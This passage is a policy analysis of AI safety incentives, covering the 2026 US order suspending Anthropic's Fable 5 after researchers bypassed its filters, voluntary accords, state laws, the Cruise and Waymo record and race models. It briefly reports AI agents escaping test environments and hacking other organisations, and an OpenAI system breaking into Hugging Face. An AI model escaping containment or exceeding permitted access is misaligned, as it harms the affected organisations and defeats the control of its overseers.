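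On 12 June the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. It then used export-control powers to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without permission. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had switched off both models for everyone.

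The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's view that the company put its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated like a weapon. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly". Other officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* that Anthropic had ignored a recent executive order on cybersecurity and released Fable knowing that someone might get past its filters.

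A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the method revealed as minor and said other public models could find them too. The company had spent weeks testing the filters with the American and British governments and outside firms, and nobody had found a general way past them. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect protection was probably impossible. The company argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

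Part of the disagreement may be about tone. Both accounts imply that Anthropic first argued that the problem wasn't serious, and an official who wanted a quick repair could easily have heard this as a refusal. Anthropic has offered more evidence about the danger than the government, whose letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. These were the company's own tests, but it named the models, so others can repeat them.

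The Amazon report was not the only reason for the order. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved access to an earlier version of Mythos for 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had given access to about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over whether the armed forces could use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

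The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to tell them quickly about serious misuse. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

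The order lasted 18 days, so it was a setback rather than a lasting restriction. At the 5% discount rate in the first section's model, an 18-day delay reduces a technology's value by about 0.25%. A company loses more, because AI models go out of date quickly. If a new model leads the market for six months, 18 days is a tenth of that time. The threat of another order could do more damage than the first one. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes a Deutsche Bank strategist who thought lasting controls would be bad news for American technology firms and for anyone who expects rapid adoption of AI. But a later order might fail in court. One legal researcher told Herrera and Nolan that the first was on "very shaky legal ground", and Lawfare doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

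### Did the safeguards make the order more likely?

Anthropic had told the public that Fable was safe to release because of its filters. Any way of bypassing them could therefore make it look as though the company had released something dangerous, even if the same information was available elsewhere. Breaches of Britain's limit on fracking tremors similarly became news. Less capable models could reportedly do everything described in the Amazon report, but the government did not order their developers to withdraw them.

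Removing the filters would have done little to help, because officials feared the abilities that the filters were blocking. It may be better to agree in advance which failures matter. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would consider how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easily people could discover it. The scale would protect deployment only if officials accepted it, and the companies writing it would benefit from low ratings.

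Fable's safeguards also had drawbacks that customers could see. Many users complained that the filters blocked too much, even before Anthropic tightened them. The company began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. That is a reasonable precaution against hackers, but most Americans already expect AI to make their personal information less secure.

### Did the warnings invite the order?

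Some critics blamed Anthropic's public statements rather than its filters. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the company was reaping what it had sown with its "ridiculous fear-mongering". The Financial Times tried to measure how Anthropic's tone differed from OpenAI's, and Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reprinted the results. In 2026, words about risk, regulation or restrictions made up 5 in every 1,000 that Anthropic and Amodei published, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times and OpenAI used it 30 times.

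These counts show that Anthropic talked about danger far more than its rival, but they don't show that officials acted because of it. Some of the words, such as "vulnerability", are hard to avoid when describing a model that finds flaws in software. Anthropic had roughly halved its use of such language since 2023, so if the warnings alone had caused the order, it should have come sooner.

Later in June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request, and Altman complained that the process wasn't "optimal". OpenAI had used an eighth as much of this language, so the restriction suggests that officials were reacting mainly to what the models could do. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues this. *Fable's Iron Curtain* adds that Amodei may just have foreseen how governments would respond to such models,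 although a clash of personalities also seems to have contributed to the order.

But OpenAI received a request before its full launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its own. Anthropic's warnings may help explain the difference. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that White House officials had taken the company's concerns about Mythos seriously, and Sacks used its own lobbying against it. Someone who has heard for months that a model is dangerous will take a report of a broken safeguard more seriously. The warnings probably made the government act faster and more harshly, but it would have intervened in some way anyway because of the model's abilities and the fear of Chinese access.

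Anthropic had asked for a law with clear rules and a fair procedure for blocking unsafe releases. Critics found it ironic when the company was then regulated, but the June order was improvised, and it came ten days after an executive order had stated that the government was not creating a licensing system for AI. A clear procedure might have protected Anthropic better than staying silent about regulation would have.

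### The White House accord

Public pressure grew over the summer. In July the public learned that an OpenAI system had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. According to *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026), reporters found in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Company leaders and engineers were also warning more openly about the risk of human extinction.

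On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The signatories included leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check that they work, and a board committee at each company to study the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports these terms and notes that the companies already did some of this or had promised to.

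Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he expected the companies to police each other because a serious failure would put all of them at risk. American nuclear utilities policed each other for that reason, but they had detailed inspections, insurance premiums that depended on the results, and a regulator that could close a plant. The accord has none of these. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry.

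Outside auditors would improve on Responsible Care, whose members at first graded themselves. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can get an unreliable certificate, as Vale did for its dam at Brumadinho, which later collapsed. Critics quoted by the Associated Press called the text vague and wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

Demand for AI laws continued after the accord. Five weeks later the Democrats won control of Congress, and they plan to introduce many AI bills when they take over in January 2027. Pandey expects some populist Republicans to join them. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Democrats also want technology executives to testify, and that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas the executives would receive.

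This is roughly what the model of heading off legislation predicts, since opponents had already organised and the accord offered little new. The accord may never have been meant to replace a law, because its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. However, the planned bills may not become law, since Trump can veto them until January 2029 and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The accord could still give cautious members of Congress a reason to wait.

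### From published policies to legal duties

American states have already turned one voluntary measure, the publishing of safety frameworks, into law. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy describing which dangerous abilities it would test for and what protection it would add if it found them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents over the next eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks.

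California's legislature then passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after many AI companies objected. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported the bill and pointed out that it would require what leading companies already did.

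New York followed with the RAISE Act. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In both states, the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | Voluntary policies | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
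|---|---|---|---|
| In force | From 2023 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Company decides whether to publish | Must publish | Must publish |
| Serious incidents | No general duty to report | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The voluntary frameworks therefore gave lawmakers a template instead of preventing legislation. A legislature that wants to act quickly can copy a measure that companies have already shown to be practical, and the companies can hardly call it impossible. SB 53 also fixes a weakness that Anthropic admitted in 2024, which was that nobody outside a company could check whether it followed its own policy. Under the law, a company can be fined for breaking its published framework or making false statements about it. It can still weaken the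 framework, but it must publish and explain the change.

The frameworks' effect on deployment depends on how strict the law would have been without them as a template. SB 1047 suggests that California's legislature was willing to pass a much stricter law, and the frameworks may have made a milder one look sufficient. But lobbying, the veto and competition with other states also favored a milder law. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires permission before a release, and fines of $1 million are trivial for companies of this size. These laws have slowed AI far less than an export order that relied on powers designed for other purposes.

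The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's requirements are also partly based on what AI companies were already doing. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that commits signatories to having a safety framework, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the law.

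Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which act on their own for long periods, had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the law exempts models that a company is still researching, so the Commission may lack the power to act.

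If the investigations go ahead, openness will have caused the companies trouble in the short run. The history of self-driving cars suggests that developers would still be making a mistake if they responded by disclosing less.

### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving taxis are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in AI. In August 2023 California allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. They used similar technology on the same streets under the same regulators. General Motors owned most of Cruise, and Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

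On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what they could do. It also said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate later found that its staff had tried to play it all over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

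Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. Both were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. That December General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand in a crowded market. The suspension probably wasn't the only reason, but it had set Cruise back a year while its competitor kept growing.

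Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024, less than five months after Cruise's suspension, California allowed it to expand to Los Angeles. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 in early 2026. Unlike the owner of Japan's Onagawa nuclear plant, Waymo hardly suffered for another company's accident. California issues permits to each company separately and collects crash reports from each, so officials could punish Cruise without stopping the rest of the industry. Their complaint about Cruise's honesty also didn't apply to Waymo.

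Waymo has published unusually detailed safety data. In 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, it reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and about 80% fewer with any injury. Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, and it depends on estimates of how often people crash without reporting it, but the difference in injuries is too large for small errors in those estimates to explain. The distance is too short to show much about deaths, because at the average American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only one or two fatal crashes.

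This record hasn't ended opposition. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. That autumn, one of its cars had killed a popular neighbourhood cat, which led a San Francisco politician to demand local votes on driverless taxis. In Boston, city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every car, with support from the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers. Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis in New York State outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature.

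Waymo can fix its safety problem with school buses, but a lower crash rate gives drivers who expect to lose work no reason to feel reassured. They may have more to fear from a taxi that works well. Waymo's safety helped it keep operating in the cities where it already ran, but in Boston and New York it also needed the consent of people who mainly objected to being replaced.

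## What a developer gains by investing in safety voluntarily

Waymo kept much of the benefit of its safety record because California could punish Cruise alone. Companies that make general-purpose AI models can't rely on being treated separately. If one of them caused a disaster, lawmakers might restrict them all, so a company that prevents a disaster also protects its competitors. Whether a company will pay for safety voluntarily depends on how much of the benefit it keeps and what else it gets in return.

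### One developer's calculation

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a lasting restriction on AI would cost the industry $1,000 billion, and one developer could lower the chance of that restriction by one percentage point if it spent $4 billion on testing, security and slower releases. The reduction has an expected value of $10 billion to the industry, but a developer with a quarter of the market gets only $2.5 billion of that. The developer would lose $1.5 billion, so it doesn't spend the money, and the industry misses a net gain of $6 billion.

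If safer products attract customers and reduce the developer's liability, and this is worth another $2 billion, its total return rises to $4.5 billion and it will spend the money. In general, a developer invests if

market share × fall in the chance of a restriction × cost of the restriction + private returns > cost of the measures

Now suppose the industry consists of four such developers, and the effects of their measures add up. The table gives one developer's net gain in billions of dollars.

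| | Its rivals do nothing | All three rivals invest |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't invest | 0 | 7.5 |
| It invests, with no private returns | −1.5 | 6.0 |
| It invests, with private returns of $2 billion | 0.5 | 8.0 |

Without private returns from investing in safety, each developer does better by leaving it to its rivals, although all four would gain $6 billion if they all invested. The chemical industry had the same problem with free riding. Private returns of more than $1.5 billion would make investing the better choice for a developer, whatever its rivals do.

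The one-percentage-point reduction is the most doubtful number, since testing models won't win over voters who object to data centres. If the measures lowered the chance of a restriction by only 0.1 percentage points, they would be worth $1 billion to the industry and $250 million to the developer. Protecting deployment would then be a poor reason to spend $4 billion, even for the industry as a whole.

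### What careful developers get in return

Economists usually expect customers to pay more for a safer product if they can tell it is safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that buyers of AI can tell, because even experts struggle to predict how a complex model will fail. Business customers should be better judges than the public, because they can run their own tests and demand documents. Anthropic tells them that its attention to safety makes its models less risky to buy. This suggests that the company thinks safety attracts customers, but it doesn't show how much revenue safety brings in.

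Customers also want some kinds of safety more than others. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but has less reason to pay for one that can't help a stranger attack a power grid. Trout makes a similar distinction between accidents that hurt a product's buyers, which markets discourage fairly well, and accidents that hurt other people. An attack on a power grid would be more likely than a data leak to lead to a lasting restriction, so customers may reward the safety measures that do least to prevent such a restriction. They may even dislike the measures that do more, as many users disliked the hacking filters on Anthropic's Fable 5.

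Some customers leave because of a developer's limits on how its AI is used. In early 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American company. The Pentagon also signed deals with competitors that accepted fewer restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*.

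Liability is a more promising source of private returns. In the United States, people harmed by a careless company can already sue it for negligence, even without a law about AI. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. A precaution that began as a voluntary commitment can therefore become the industry standard.

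A court can fault a company for skipping a precaution even if few others take it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A developer that shows a test to be cheap and effective therefore makes it harder for its rivals to justify skipping it. If they adopt the test too, the careful developer is no longer at a disadvantage.

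Good records may also reduce what a company has to pay. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers on the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and loans easier to get. But if a company's records show that its engineers knew about a danger and released the model anyway, those records help the people suing it.

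Liability gives companies much less reason to prevent catastrophes than the full harm would justify, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. A measure that halves the chance saves other people an expected $4.5 billion and the company $0.5 billion.

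Insurance could reward careful developers with lower premiums, but it also gives them less reason to be careful, since the insurer pays for the damage. In some industries, insurers have more than offset this effect by inspecting their customers, funding safety research and even lobbying for stricter rules. In others, they have underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout collects examples of both. Ordinary policies also typically exclude catastrophic risks, so voluntary insurance probably gives developers little reason to prevent a disaster.

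Safety may help a company recruit and keep researchers, many of whom clearly care about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other companies joined the calls for action in July 2026 that preceded OpenAI's recent proposal for shared limits. But companies don't always do what their staff want. After employees protested against a military contract in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that it later fired employees who protested against a contract with Israel, and dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

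A reputation for safety can also attract people who will leave if they think the company isn't living up to it. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes how researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The head of Anthropic's alignment research publicly agreed.

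Regulators don't always reward careful companies. Waymo kept its permits, but Anthropic received the June 2026 order. Safety pays better when officials can restrict one company at a time. Suppose our developer would lose $250 billion from a restriction aimed only at itself, and its measures also lower the chance of that by one percentage point. It alone gains another $2.5 billion. This brings its return to $5 billion, so it will spend the $4 billion without help from customers or courts.

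### Why competition weakens these rewards

A company will normally spend on safety only until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. Speed is worth more in a race, so Askell and colleagues expect racing companies to move money from safety to faster development. Each company that does this leaves its rivals further behind, which gives them a reason to cut safety too.

In the example, suppose the safety measures delay a new model and the developer loses $1 billion of profit to its rivals. The industry as a whole loses nothing, because the rivals earn that profit instead. But the measures now cost the developer $5 billion, which is more than its return of $4.5 billion, so it drops them.

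Drug companies, like AI companies, gain by being first, but they don't usually skip trials. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug very costly for its maker. AI companies faced much weaker versions of these pressures in 2019. California and the EU have since added legal duties, but no AI company in the United States needs the kind of approval that drug companies need.

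The argument depends on how valuable being first is. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which is sometimes worth more than a head start. They also treat the assumption that companies care only about profit as a worst case, and doubt that it is true. People who run AI companies may accept a smaller profit to avoid hurting anyone, but in a close race they may tell themselves that a less careful rival would do more harm if it won.

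### When promises work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this race mathematically. Two developers compete for a large prize, which they share if they tie. At each step, a developer can take precautions, which cost time and money, or skip them and move faster. A developer that skips precautions may have a disaster and lose everything.

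The model measures rewards per unit of time, so a developer also gains by finishing sooner. Suppose skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, and a careful developer that won alone would get 100. The table leaves out the small profits and costs during development.

| Risk of disaster | Each gets if both are careful | Each expects if both skip precautions | If only one skips them |
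|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | It expects 120, the careful one gets 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | It expects 75, the careful one gets 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | It expects 15, the careful one gets 0 |

At a 50% risk, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but each gains by skipping precautions whatever the other does. At 90%, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless should be careful, since it can then expect 25 instead of about 11. If s is how many times faster a reckless developer moves, private and shared interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between

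1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, this range runs from a 33% to a 78% risk of disaster. Below 33%, both developers do better if neither takes precautions, and Han and colleagues regard punishing them as over-regulation. But the model includes only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also did more harm to other people than the prize is worth, careful development would be better overall even at a risk of 20%.

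Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be careful. A promise takes effect only if both developers agree. A developer that refuses can race without punishment, but one that promises and then cheats loses speed, dropping from 1.5 to 0.5 in the main examples. The model has 100 developers, who tend to copy whoever is doing best.

When punishing a cheater slowed the punisher only a little, most developers raced openly at low risk. At moderate risk, the most successful developers made promises, kept them and punished cheaters. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheater, some developers broke their promises. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

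The successful developers were careful only if their rival had also promised to be, and raced if it refused. A rival therefore gained no advantage by refusing to promise. A company that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do gives them a chance to overtake it.

In the four-developer example, a company that breaks a promise to invest in safety gains $1.5 billion if the others keep theirs, so the penalty has to be larger than that to deter this. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 1,500 times too small, while the EU's maximum of 3% of yearly revenue would be enough for a company with revenue above $50 billion.

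The model also assumes that outsiders always discover cheating, but they can't easily tell whether a company has shortened its safety tests. If they discovered only one violation in three, the penalty would have to exceed $4.5 billion.

### What developers have done

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on outside testing and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

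A zero means that a company disclosed nothing relevant. It may still have acted, and companies have good reasons to keep security details secret. But outsiders can't punish a company for breaking a promise if they can't tell that it did. Companies that signed the September 2026 accord promised to let outside auditors check their controls, which could help.

Anthropic gave up its own safety pledge because of competition. In 2023 it promised never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 the company replaced this promise with a commitment only to match its competitors' safety efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead."

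The new policy resembles the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model, since Anthropic will be as careful as its rivals. But in the model, the rivals have also promised to be careful and face punishment if they aren't. Without an agreement, companies that match each other could all stay at a low level of safety. The change may also have reduced trust in Anthropic, because people who saw it drop one promise have less reason to believe the next.

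Other developers have accepted real setbacks for safety. OpenAI reported that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. It said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage but gave no figure.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

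This kind of safeguard is especially useful because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. A company can't add filters to copies that other people run, or withdraw those copies after an accident. But a model that scores 81% is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and people with enough skill and money could retrain it on the missing material. Moonshot's example shows that a developer will voluntarily accept a modest loss of capability, but it is weaker evidence that developers will accept a loss large enough to make a model safe.

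### Proposals for shared limits

In November 2026, leading developers began to discuss limits that would apply to all of them. Jakub Pachocki made the first proposal, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He suggested that companies agree on limits to their models' abilities and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

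Pachocki's main metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model has learned from a huge amount of text but hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks.

OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. An improvement of 0.1 took four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one, so companies would reach a new limit much sooner than the older trend suggests.

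On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin reports that they called for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than surrender human control over the future. But they didn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. In Han and colleagues' model, promises without an effective penalty attract cheats.

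Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to a limit based on perplexity alone. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's reasons in detail.

Perplexity doesn't measure what models learn through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity score, but o1 is much more capable, scoring 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a better perplexity score than o3 but is less capable, so a limit based on perplexity could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3.

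A company could also change its training to make its score look worse without weakening the model. And if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause unintended behavior. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also wants companies to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

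These are good objections to the measure, but a better measure wouldn't solve the problem of enforcement. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own code, so other people can't easily repeat the test. Competition law might also make enforcement harder, because it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back products at their customers' expense.

Dario Amodei wants a law as well as voluntary steps. A law would bind American companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic has already done to follow them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, slower progress at the frontier, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement,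 in which AI builds its own successors.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The pause wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so it could give them time to catch up if the talks failed, although Lifland would then support resuming development. Moonshot's decision about training data suggests that Chinese developers will accept some limits, but one company's choice is very different from a national slowdown.

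### Making safety pay for every developer

A law that made all four developers in the example invest would leave each of them $6 billion better off, even without private returns. It would also remove the competitive disadvantage of delay, since nobody could overtake a careful company by skipping the same measures. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons not to rely on self-regulation: AI could do more damage than a developer could pay for, and elected governments should have a say in a technology that may transform society.

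Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect without telling companies exactly what to do. Trout proposes that the largest developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Members would help pay for each other's disasters, so they would have a reason to watch each other closely. A single insurer also wouldn't have to cut its prices to compete. Trout wouldn't let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still be carrying its own risk.

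In the example, the developer would invest if doing so cut its premium by more than $1.5 billion. Insurers would find it hard to decide how much to cut the premium, because they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the chance of one. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has a stake in the subject, but the company did not fund the research.

Outside audits can make the other rewards work better, because a customer, court or insurer can reward a developer for being careful only if it can tell which developers are careful. To avoid another certificate like the one at Brumadinho, the insurer or a government agency could choose the auditor, and the developer would only pay a fee.

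Lower liability is another possible reward. Kierans and colleagues suggest limiting what a company has to pay after an accident if a federal body has certified its safety practices. They take the idea from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the nuclear industry's liability. Such a limit could persuade companies to accept strict standards voluntarily, but it would leave victims with more of the cost of a catastrophe. It would also give companies less reason to do more than the certificate requires.

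All these measures could entrench large firms. In the example, if all four developers invest, they lower the chance of a restriction by four percentage points, which is worth $40 billion. A newcomer with 1% of the market would gain only $0.4 billion, but it would lose $4 billion if it had to adopt the same measures. A mutual owned by large developers could also set terms that newcomers couldn't meet.

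Trent objects that Anthropic's call for slower progress "functions like a moat", but whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on what it requires. A limit on the most capable models would stop the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up, whereas requiring expensive tests for every model would protect the leaders. California and New York avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller companies from their main duties, but an exempt company could still cause an accident that leads to restrictions on everyone.

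A more concentrated market would make voluntary investment in safety more attractive. In the example, a developer with more than 40% of the market would invest even without private returns. But weak competition also has drawbacks, as it did in the drug industry after 1962.

These incentives could also reward companies for looking safe rather than being safe. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, before the Fukushima accident, nuclear companies and officials in Japan followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI company could similarly pass every required test but avoid looking for dangers the tests don't cover.

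Schuett and colleagues warn that detailed rules encourage this and quickly go out of date. They would start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep models safe and secure, and have regulators closely examine how each company meets them. Rules could become more specific as people learn which measures work. But regulators need a lot of expertise to judge whether a company has met a broad principle, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have little so far. Until they have more, a company that writes good safety documents may get as much credit as one that is good at preventing accidents.
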